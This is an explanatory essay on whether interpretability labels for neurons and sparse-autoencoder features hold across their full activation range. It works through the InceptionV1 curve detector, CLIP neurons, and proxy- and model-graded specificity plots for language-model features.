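# Whether neuron and feature labels hold across the full activation range

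## What a label claims and what the activation range is

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside those layers represent. One of its most common products is the label, a short description, such as "table lamps" or "Arabic script", of the concept that one small part of a network seems to respond to. In early work, people wrote the labels or an algorithm picked them from a fixed list; language models now write millions of them. All three usually base the label on the few inputs that produce the strongest response. Moderate and weak responses are far more common, and the label may not fit those.

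### Units, activations and features

The part of a network that a label describes is called a unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say a unit can be anything in the network that outputs a single number for an input. The simplest unit is one neuron. In an image network, the unit is often a channel, which applies one filter at every location in the image and produces a grid of numbers. Researchers use either the whole grid or its mean or maximum. In a language model, a unit outputs one number for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

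A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is either off or "fires" to some degree, meaning its activation is above zero. The activation range runs from just above zero to the largest value the unit reaches on some dataset.

Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely cause of polysemanticity is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

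The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo that mixing. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. Its first half, the encoder, takes the list of neuron activations at one token, x, and computes a much longer list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original from those numbers:

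x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The constant b is fixed, each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, called a feature, and each f is the activation of its feature. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder with one penalty on the reconstruction error and another on the sum of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero. They split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most, and into 131,072 in the largest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) labelled the features of autoencoders in which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

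A feature is a unit like any other, with an activation on every input and a range that somebody has to interpret.

### How labels came to rest on the strongest activations

The habit goes back to work on image networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled a collection of images annotated, mostly pixel by pixel, to show where each of more than a thousand concepts appeared. It ran the images through a network and recorded every channel's activation at every location. For each channel, it set a threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceeded, and counted locations above the threshold as on and everything below it as off. The label was the concept whose marked area overlapped best with the "on" area, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. An overlap of just over 4% was enough for the channel to count as a detector.

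Raters checked the labels at the same end of the range. They saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether the label described most of them. They accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, counting only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human interpretation. This is decent evidence about the top 15 images, but it provides very little evidence about the rest of the activation range.

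*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a method that replaced the fixed list of concepts with free-form phrases. People described what sets of image regions had in common, for about 20,000 units in seven vision models, and a captioning model was trained on their descriptions. The formal definition starts from all inputs on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, but that set is practically endless, so the method keeps only the 15 images with the strongest activation. The paper concedes that these regions do not completely characterise what the neuron does in the network, but argues that earlier researchers had got useful information from them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the top 15 images made up 0.03% of the inputs in their own test and accounted for about 0.25% of a neuron's effect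 on the network's output.

Researchers later applied the practice to language models. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron of another language model. According to Oikarinen and Weng, GPT-4 based each label on the five text excerpts with the highest activations. Bills and colleagues also introduced simulation scoring, in which a model reads only the label and predicts the unit's activation at each token of new text. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real activations. Detection scoring takes less computation, because a model uses the label only to predict which passages activate the unit. Most evaluations of sparse autoencoder features now use one model to explain features and another to score the explanations, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

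Labelling from the top examples alone is still common. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes labels written from up to ten top-activating examples, and the baseline labels in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) come from 16. For image models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) still includes labelling from the top images among its methods. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, does not document its procedure in detail, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) infers that it follows the 2023 recipe. The same paper describes a variant that draws 15 examples at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations, which are still the top 1% for a feature that fires 100,000 times.

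There are exceptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of a feature's firings. Some researchers who do use top examples also claim less for their labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents its labels as brief anchors for the reader, not definitive names.

### Three claims behind one label

The label "harmful requests" on a feature could mean that the text contains a harmful request when the feature fires strongly, that the text contains one whenever the feature fires at all, or that the feature fires whenever a harmful request appears. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Top-activating examples give direct evidence about only the first.

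The difference matters once someone uses the feature, for example as an alarm for harmful requests. An alarm that goes off at any activation above zero will produce false alarms if the label fits only the strong activations. If the feature doesn't activate on half of all harmful requests, the alarm will miss that half, and examining activating examples won't reveal the misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use this same label to make the point that activating examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object to human ratings on similar grounds, because raters who see only the top inputs don't test the lower activations or whether all matching inputs make the neuron fire.

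Two quantities distinguish the claims. Specificity is the share of a unit's firings on which the labelled concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. Both terms come from Bricken and colleagues. Measuring either one requires a way to decide whether the concept is present. A person or a model can judge this, and for a few concepts a simple computed test, called a proxy, is enough. For example, a program can recognise Arabic letters because they occupy their own blocks in the standard character set.

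An invented unit shows how far apart the numbers can lie. It fires 1,000 times on some dataset.

| Strength of firing | Firings | Concept present | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Moderate | 250 | 175 | 70% |
| Weak | 700 | 175 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 399 | 40% |

If the single miss among the strong firings is not in the top 20, a labeller who reads the 20 top-activating examples finds the concept in every one, writes the label with full confidence, and is right about strong firing. Over all firings, though, specificity is 40%, so the unit fires more often without the concept than with it. The weak firings still carry information, because they contain more than three times as many true occurrences of the concept as the strong ones do, mixed in with 525 firings on something else.

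Suppose the concept occurs 800 times in the dataset. The unit fires on 399 of those occurrences, so its sensitivity is 50%. Ignoring the weak firings raises specificity to 75% but lowers sensitivity to 28%. Keeping only the strong firings raises specificity to 98% and lowers sensitivity to 6%. A figure for specificity or sensitivity therefore means little unless we know which part of the activation range it covers.

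The names of these two measures are easy to confuse because they vary from paper to paper. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) treats the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire, so recall is the share of firings that the label accounts for, and precision is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. By these definitions, the invented unit's label has a recall of 40% and a precision of 50%. A researcher who treats the unit as a detector of the concept would swap the two terms. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses different names for the measures, which it computes for a chosen band of activations. Its "activation coverage" corresponds to specificity and its "detection accuracy" to sensitivity.

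In medical statistics, specificity also means the share of healthy people who correctly test negative. For a unit, this would be the share of concept-free inputs on which it stays off. If the invented dataset holds a million inputs, 999,200 of them lack the concept and the unit fires on 601 of those, so its specificity in this sense is 99.94%. Any unit that fires this rarely would score at least 99.9%, whatever its label.

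### Equal widths and equal counts

Checking a label across the range requires dividing the range into bands, commonly in one of two ways. Activation intervals are bands of equal width in activation value. Bricken and colleagues divided the span from zero to a feature's maximum into 11 intervals and sampled from each, because they thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on the top examples. They write that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one concept until one inspects the lower activations. Activation quantiles are bands that hold equal numbers of firings, whatever their width. Paulo and colleagues tested sampling from deciles, which are quantiles that each hold a tenth of the firings. They also describe the 2023 procedure as sampling from "quantiles", although it did not, so a paper that uses the word may not have sampled from quantiles.

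The two schemes can produce very different descriptions of the same unit. If a unit fires 10,000 times, its activations might follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a simple model of many weak firings and few strong ones. The share of firings above a value a is then e⁻ᵃ, and the largest activation will be around 9.2.

- The lower half of the range, up to 4.6, holds 99% of the firings.
- The top tenth by width begins at about 8.3 and holds two or three firings.
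- The top tenth by count holds 1,000 firings and begins at 2.3, only a quarter of the way up.

"The top tenth" can therefore mean two or three extreme cases, or a thousand firings with a typical activation of about 3, a third of the maximum. A labeller who reads the 20 strongest examples sees no activations below about 6.2. Decile sampling takes nine tenths of its examples from below 2.3 and rarely includes an extreme one.

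The choice of bands also affects averages. In the table above, the plain average of the three specificities is 64%, but the specificity over all firings is 40%. The plain average is higher because it gives the 50 strong firings as much weight as the 700 weak ones. Both figures are correct, but the average over bands describes a unit that fires equally often at every strength, and few units are likely to behave that way. Another weakness of equal-width intervals is that their edges depend on the largest activation in the dataset. With a million firings from the same exponential distribution, the maximum would be about 13.8, and every equal-width edge would be 50% higher, while the quantile edges would hardly move. Firings that had counted as strong under equal-width intervals would then count as moderate.

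Some newer autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero unless the value exceeds a threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. A feature's weakest activations are therefore those just above its threshold, and they can be large numbers. If the range is divided into equal-width intervals starting from zero, the lowest intervals can be empty. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that in one layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B model, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of it.

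## Checking one neuron across its whole range: the curve detector

Dividing the activation range into bands only helps if someone examines what each band contains. In 2020, researchers did this by hand for one neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs. The neuron, 3b:379 (channel 379 in layer 3b), is one of ten in that layer that seem to detect curves, each at its own orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes curve detectors as probably the best-characterised neurons in the network.

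The researchers wanted to persuade sceptics that at least some neurons track something a person could name. Most people in the field already accepted that image networks form edge detectors in their first layer, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so the researchers could test the neuron on images whose contents they controlled.

### Four claims about one neuron

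It was easy to show that the image reliably contains a curve when the neuron fires strongly. The researchers expected more argument over four further claims:

- **Causality:** the curve itself makes the neuron fire, not something that tends to accompany curves.
- **Generality:** the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours, brightnesses and textures.
- **Purity:** the neuron has no meaningful second function, and its weak responses to edges and angles are by-products of the way the network detects curves.
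- **Family:** the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

Top-activating examples can't show whether a neuron is pure, and neither can feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, feature visualization always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images, so the neurons are unlikely to respond about equally to two different things. But it would also produce curves every time for a neuron that responded strongly to curves and weakly to fur. Detecting the response to fur requires looking at weak activations.

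Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, later proved a general version of this point. Without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which inputs give it its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, doesn't guarantee that we can tell whether its activation on another input is closer to the highest or the lowest.

### From full curves to opposing curves

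The researchers first measured how often and how strongly the neuron fires. They used its value before ReLU, which also shows how far the neuron is from firing when it is off. This value averaged about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. Positive values followed an exponential distribution.

They then sampled images at random from different levels and laid them out in order:

| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
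|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like those from feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines and images without arcs, plus some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation |

ReLU discards the negative values, but they are still informative. A curve facing the wrong way lowers the neuron's value more than an image with no curve does, as we'd expect if the neuron computes something like a graded match to one particular curve.

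To test the pattern more carefully, one author sorted over 800 images into four groups without seeing their activations. The sample contained the same number of images from each 100-unit activation bin, so rare strong activations were represented as well as common weak ones. A "curve" had roughly the right orientation and crossed most of the image. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45° from the right orientation, and an "unrelated" image had no curve.

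The groups separated cleanly by activation, but many images that made the neuron fire were in neither of the two groups that fit the label.

### Faint curves and drawn shapes

To find out why these images made the neuron fire, the researchers used attribution, which traces an activation back to its causes. Attribution is unusually simple for 3b:379 because the neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, 3a, plus a constant. Multiplying each 3a activation by its weight gives that activation's contribution, which can be positive or negative. The researchers then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into a picture of what raised or lowered the neuron's value.

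Many of the images without an obvious curve contained a faint one. The labeller had struggled with these images because looking at hundreds of curves produced afterimages and made it hard to tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The researchers concluded that the neuron was better than a human at detecting faint curves.

Many of the strongest natural examples were clocks, so a labeller who saw only those might have called 3b:379 a clock detector. Attribution helped here too, but drawn curves are a more direct test because the researcher knows exactly what is in the image. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. The response depended on orientation, but it persisted across a wide range of radii and was largely unaffected by colour or by whether the shape was filled in.

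The drawings also helped explain the weak activations. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. An angle produced a response when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and the response was strongest when the whole angle most resembled that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. This fits the purity claim well, since edges and corners contain part of what the neuron responds to.

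It also raises the question of whether 3b:379 is an edge detector that prefers bent edges. Later work on the same layer is some evidence against this. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on rotated and flipped copies of images. A line looks the same after half a turn. The line feature Gorton examined had this symmetry, but the curve features matched themselves only after a full turn.

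The drawn curves also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron's response is less smooth than the sampled images suggest. In layers before 3b, many curve neurons also responded weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the researchers called an echo. The neurons in 3b had no echoes, and the result for 3b is more convincing because the same test did find them in earlier layers.

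### How well the evidence supports purity

The blind labelling is good evidence that the images become less curve-like as activation falls. The labeller was an author who knew the hypothesis and may have been generous about what counted as an imperfect curve. But the labeller couldn't see the activations and so had no easy way to favour strong images over weak ones. Such bias would mostly affect the overall share of curves, not the trend. The exact shares are less certain, especially since only one person labelled the images and we can't tell how often two people would agree.

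The labelling alone is limited evidence of purity, because none of the four groups was for a second concept. If 3b:379 had responded weakly to dog faces, they would have gone into the "unrelated" group with every other image that lacked a curve. The case for purity therefore depends heavily on what the researchers found when they re-examined the images in that group using attribution.

That second look was not blind, because the researchers knew that the images had made the neuron fire and were looking at attribution pictures meant to show why. Layer 3a also has curve detectors. If one of them responds by mistake to a patch of texture, the attribution picture will show a curve there, even if a person couldn't find one in the photograph. So a faint curve in the attribution picture shows that 3b:379 fired for its usual internal reason, which supports purity, but it doesn't show that the photograph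 contains a curve. A fresh labeller could have tested this by searching for faint curves in the disputed photographs, mixed with similar ones that had left the neuron off.

Sample size is another limit. If the 800 images had filled 25 bins evenly, each bin would have held 32. A sample of 32 would have about a one in twenty chance of missing a second concept that accounted for 9% of the firings in that bin. Since weak firings are so common, 9% of a weak bin could be more than all the strong firings combined. The researchers concluded that any second function would have to be rare, which is about as much as a sample this size can support.

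In the follow-up paper *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied purity through the network's weights. They worked out how earlier neurons combine to detect curves, then built artificial curve neurons by hand on the same principles. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons behaved approximately like the natural ones. This strongly supports the account of how the neuron detects curves, but it is weaker evidence about how the neuron responds to other inputs, because the comparison used only curves.

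Even if the neuron is pure, the label "curve" may not fit most of its firings. Purity requires only that the weak activations come from the same computation as the strong ones, so a weak response to a straight edge is compatible with purity but not with specificity, which requires an actual curve. A more accurate label for the whole range might be "resemblance to a curve at this orientation", though the resemblance is usually slight.

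### Why there was no precision-recall curve

The usual way to evaluate a detector is a precision-recall curve, which plots precision (here, specificity) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold. The researchers decided against publishing one because recall would have depended mostly on labelling errors.

For example, suppose the neuron fires strongly on 1,000 out of a million image patches, and these are exactly the patches that contain a curve. True recall for strong firing is then 100%. But if the labeller mistakenly finds a curve in 1% of the remaining 999,000 patches, this adds 9,990 false curves, and measured recall falls to 9%.

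When the researchers weighted their labels by how common each activation level was, most of the images labelled as curves seemed to be ones on which the neuron fired weakly or not at all. They thought labelling error and the rarity of clear curves were at least partly responsible. They may be right, which is a good reason not to trust the result, but curves the neuron really missed would look the same on the graph, so its sensitivity remains unknown. The researchers also questioned whether frequency was the right measure, and proposed weighting each activation by its size.

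### Is the curve detector typical?

Curve detectors also occur in models other than InceptionV1. The 2020 researchers reported finding them in every vision model they had explored in detail, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve features in the second layer of a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Each one responds to a specific angle, and together they cover the full circle. These findings show that curve detectors are common, but not that other kinds of neuron are equally clean.

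There are reasons to expect that many are not. A curve is a simple shape that can be slightly wrong in obvious ways, such as being too flat or turned by 20 degrees. It is less clear what a slightly wrong example of "Arabic script" would be. Layer 3b also contains neurons that respond to curves at two very different orientations. The researchers picked 3b:379 for close study from a family they already believed to be meaningful. They expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it, so repeating the work by hand for thousands of neurons would be impractical.

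*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to three neurons more abstract than the curve detector. The neurons are in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and each responds to a person or topic in photographs, drawings and written words. The team charted how the mix of image categories changed with each neuron's activation. They divided the range from the most negative value to the most positive into equally wide bins and took a fixed number of images from each, searching through millions of images to fill the most extreme bins. The person who had labelled the curve images sorted more than 1,500 images for the project without seeing the activations.

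The chart for a "Donald Trump" neuron used about 650 images. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. For a "mental illness" neuron, the strongest activations came from concepts related to mental illness, low and middle activations included ordinary sadness, and negative values came from scenes such as sport and music events. In both cases the label describes the strongest of a broader set of associations. The third chart, based on more than 400 images, was for an "East Africa" neuron whose main subject changed from flags and country names at strong activations to people's ethnicity at medium ones.

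These results make the curve detector look like a favourable case. Weak firing on Mike Pence is related to the label "Donald Trump", but it would be a false alarm for someone using the neuron to find pictures of Trump. We can't tell from three hand-picked neurons how common such patterns are. In a random sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable.

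Like the curve study, the charts show specificity at each activation strength but not sensitivity. For the Trump neuron, the team partly made up for this by searching the web for photographs of various public figures giving speeches and measuring how strongly the neuron responded to each person. Starting from the concept in this way can reveal misses that activation bins hide, although the team acknowledged that images from a search engine may not be representative.

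### From neurons to features, and from features to a continuum

By 2024 researchers had largely moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoder features, and Gorton returned to InceptionV1 with the newer method. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* covers five early layers. To avoid relying on the top examples, Gorton divided each feature's activation range into ten equally wide intervals and drew random examples from them.

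Gorton found curve features for several orientations that the original curve neurons did not cover. One neuron that responded to two orientations split mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. The double-curve feature became weaker when Gorton increased the penalty that keeps most features off, which suggests that it was partly an artifact of the autoencoder.

Gorton also displayed one feature from each layer across the ten intervals and judged all five to be quite interpretable throughout. The evidence is much thinner than for 3b:379. Gorton offers the features as examples, doesn't claim to have shown the trend systematically, and judged them by looking at images, without blind labels or counts for each interval. The training data also favoured image positions with large activations. This was a reasonable way to save computation on backgrounds, but it may have meant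 the autoencoders were trained on less of the input that produces weak firing.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2020 study, questions whether a separate label for each curve detector makes sense. It argues that the curve neurons and Gorton's features are all partial views of a single continuous representation of orientation. The team trained an autoencoder whose basic unit is a block of several directions rather than a single direction. One block remained active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the block showed which way the curve faced. Three repeating patterns, which complete one, two and three cycles per full turn, accounted for 89% of the block's variation.

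If Fel and colleagues are right, some of the ambiguity at moderate activations arises because a single number reflects both how strongly a curve is present and how it is oriented. A clear curve turned 30° from the preferred orientation and a fainter curve at exactly the right angle could give 3b:379 the same moderate activation. The block represents the two quantities separately, with its overall size indicating the curve's strength and its internal coordinates indicating the orientation. With a single neuron, a labeller has to look at the images to find out which has changed.

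## Specificity at each activation strength in language model features

The curve study depended on one person sorting about 800 images, and that person's mistakes limited what the result could show. Some concepts in text can be identified without a human judge, using a proxy such as the test for Arabic letters. A proxy can run on millions of tokens, which gives a decent sample of even rare strong activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used proxies to check four features of a small language model at every activation strength.

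### From a proxy to a coloured histogram

To make a specificity plot, a researcher chooses a proxy for the concept, then records the proxy score and the feature's activation for every token in a large sample of text. The researcher plots a histogram of the activations above zero and colours each bar by the proxy scores of its tokens. The share of a bar in the concept's colour is the feature's specificity in that band of activations. If a feature fired only on Arabic, every bar would be the Arabic colour.

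The proxies that Bricken and colleagues used are log-likelihood ratios:

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

Here s is a string of tokens that ends at the token being scored. P(s | context) is the probability of that string in the context of interest, such as Arabic text, and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. A positive score means the string is more likely in that context than in general. The team chose a logarithm because a feature adds to the model's output scores in proportion to its activation, and those output scores are on a log scale. A feature may also respond to earlier tokens, so the program scores strings of several lengths that end at the same token and keeps the highest score.

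P(s) is easy to estimate by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For Arabic, the team got the other probability from Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

Dividing by P(s) leaves log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ). The denominator is the share of Arabic script in a random sample of the dataset, about 0.13%. The numerator is 1 if every character in the string comes from an Arabic Unicode block, and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise.

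With natural logarithms, a complete Arabic letter scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. A space scores about −16.4, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, because every string that ends at the space contains a character from outside the Arabic blocks. Punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts gets the same score for the same reason.

Fragments of letters can get intermediate scores. The model's tokenizer splits many Arabic letters into two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself, and the program scores a lone fragment using the fraction of its occurrences that belong to Arabic script. For example, the second half of the Arabic letter ث is also the second half of the Russian letter Ы. If a fifth of its occurrences were Arabic, it would score about 5.0 even in a Russian word. The proxy can therefore be too generous as well as too strict. The generous errors could make this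 feature in particular look more specific than it is, because it typically fires on the last token of a split letter.

### The Arabic feature

The plot shows that the feature is specific to Arabic script overall but much less so when it fires weakly. The last column compares each figure with the share of all tokens that are Arabic, which is 0.13%.

| Tokens on which the feature is active | Arabic script | Relative to all text |
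|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | about 190 times |
| All activations above zero | 81% | about 620 times |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 times |

If the feature were used to detect Arabic, about three quarters of its weakest activations would be false positives. Even so, these activations raise the probability of Arabic from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 4.

The overall figure of 81% would be much lower for a feature with the same specificity at each strength but a larger share of weak firings. For the overall figure to reach 81%, barely active tokens can make up no more than about 23% of this feature's firings, even if every other firing has a specificity of 98%. So this feature doesn't have the large majority of faint, mostly irrelevant firings that the invented unit in the first section had.

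Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting point, and trained another autoencoder on its activations. This autoencoder also learned an Arabic feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The second feature was more specific than the first for activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the errors at weak activations therefore seem to come from the particular training run rather than from something about Arabic text that would confuse any model.

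The plot can also expose a bad label. The team drew one for the neuron whose activations were most similar to the Arabic feature's, and found that it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. The feature's clean plot is more impressive given that the same test on the same model did not produce one for every unit.

### Errors that belong to the proxy

The second feature responds to DNA sequences, written as long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The proxy treats DNA as a random string of these letters, each with a probability of 1/4. This gives "CAT" a probability of 1/64, far higher than its frequency in ordinary text. If "CAT" made up one in 100,000 tokens, the ratio would be above 1,500, and every mention of a CAT scan would count as DNA. To avoid this, the program only scores groups of at least two tokens.

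All ten randomly chosen examples with activations above 6.0 were DNA, but with so few examples, a true specificity of 74% would still give this result about one time in twenty. At lower activations, the feature often fired where the proxy found no DNA. On the plot, this looks just like the Arabic feature's weak activations.

The team examined random examples from four activation levels, including zero, and separated those the proxy accepted from those it rejected. In all but two of the cases where the feature and proxy disagreed, the feature did indicate DNA. For example, the proxy failed on "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation after the 5 in "5'-TCT", a standard way of marking one end of a DNA strand. When the researchers switched the feature off there, the model got worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

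So the raw plot understated this feature's specificity at low activations, possibly by a lot. The punctuation in the second example is not DNA, however, so the firing is correct only if "DNA" is read more generously to mean that a sequence is present or about to start. As with the faint curves, the people who re-examined the disagreements already believed in the feature, but they had better grounds here because anyone can check that TGG AGT is a piece of genetic code.

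A proxy can also be too broad. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols, and its proxy gives each of the 64 characters a probability of 1/64. A two-character token therefore has a probability of 1 in 4,096 under the proxy, so it scores highly if it makes up only one in a million tokens of ordinary text. Almost any run of short, unusual tokens also scores highly. This includes strings of hexadecimal digits, which are a different format and have a separate feature in the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues describe the base64 feature as quite specific, but if it mistakenly fired on hexadecimal, that would also appear as correct in their plot.

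The Hebrew feature's strong activations are mostly on Hebrew. Many of the exceptions are spaces and punctuation, which the proxy rejects for the same reason as in Arabic. Its weak activations include other languages with non-Latin scripts. These are real errors, because a program can easily recognise Hebrew by its distinct character blocks.

Even a perfect proxy would only test whether the label is true when the feature fires, so the label could still be too broad. The smallest autoencoder had one feature that seemed to fire on all base64 text. In the larger one, three features covered the same text, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. All four features fire on base64, so their plots could show equally high specificity for the label "base64". A specificity plot tests neither of the conditions that *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*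 argues a monosemantic unit must meet. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation.

Bricken and colleagues write that they cherry-picked these four features to be easier to analyse. Unlike most concepts, scripts and codes have their own alphabets. The team gives a feature for text about fantasy games as an example of one without a simple proxy.

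### Rating 412 intervals by hand

To find out about more typical features, the team went back to human judgement. One of the authors rated a random set of features and neurons blind. The examples came from 11 equally wide activation intervals, and the annotator scored each interval separately. For each unit, the annotator first formed an interpretation from examples across the whole range and from the output tokens that the unit made more likely, and then gave points as follows:

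| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether output tokens that didn't fit had a clearly different size of effect | 0–1 |
| How narrow the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a unit whose output tokens all fit can't earn the extra point for ones that don't.

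The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median interval from a feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. Intervals with higher activations fit the interpretation better than those with lower activations.

This is the best evidence in the 2023 work that specificity generally declines at weak activations, because it doesn't depend on four favourable cases. The annotator saw the whole activation range before settling on an interpretation, which avoids the usual bias towards the top examples. But this also made the test somewhat easier for the weak intervals than it would be with most published labels, because the annotator could choose a description that covered them.

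The total score measures fit only roughly, because just 5 of its 14 points depend on whether the tokens in the interval match the interpretation. An interval with no match could score 9, although the annotator would probably become less confident and take off points elsewhere. The median of 12 is stronger evidence of fit, because an interval needs at least 3 of those 5 points to reach it.

The annotator also rated only about two and a half intervals per unit on average, so at most 25 of the 162 units can have had all 11 rated. That is enough to show a trend across many features, but not to determine how far down the range a particular feature's label holds. Because the intervals are equally wide and most firings are weak, a typical firing probably fits its label less well than a typical interval does.

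The ratings also exclude 460 of the autoencoder's 4,096 features, about 11%, which either never fired in a large sample or fired on less than one token in a million. Excluding them makes sense if the aim was to study working features, but it means the results are not an average over all the features the autoencoder learned.

### A language model as the judge

Neither method was practical for a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Many of the features seemed to respond to abstract concepts that no simple program could recognise.

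The team therefore replaced the proxy with a grader. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, a proposed label and a piece of text on which the feature had fired, and asked for a grade:

- **3:** the label cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature.
- **2:** the label is loosely related to that text, or is related to the context near it.
- **1:** the label is only vaguely related to the context, or is related to a more distant part of it.
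- **0:** the label is irrelevant to the whole context.

Claude graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the team plotted how often each grade occurred at each activation level. The plots resemble the coloured histogram for Arabic, but they show four grades instead of a computed score. Getting a single specificity figure from them requires deciding which grades count as a fit. For example, a passage about a different bridge in San Francisco might get a 1 or a 2 for the label "Golden Gate Bridge", and whether to treat it as a partial match or a false positive depends on what the feature is used for.

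All four features had the same pattern as in 2023. Claude judged the texts that strongly activated them to be highly consistent with the labels, and specificity fell as activations weakened. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A "transit infrastructure" feature fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

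The second case is more interesting because a through-hole has something in common with a tunnel, although it is not transit infrastructure. A label such as "ways of getting through or across something" might fit the whole range better, but it would describe the strong activations less precisely. This is a general problem with using specificity to choose labels, because making a label vaguer almost always raises its specificity score, and a label that fit every possible text would score 100%. The 2023 rubric partly guards against this by giving points for a narrow interpretation.

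However, weak activations may not typically involve related concepts. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay by a researcher from another team, notes that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's median activation is graded "irrelevant" on the published plot. It estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. The estimate comes from looking at the graph, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if the median is right, Claude graded at least half of the activations as irrelevant to the bridge, and neighbouring landmarks account for only some of the rest.

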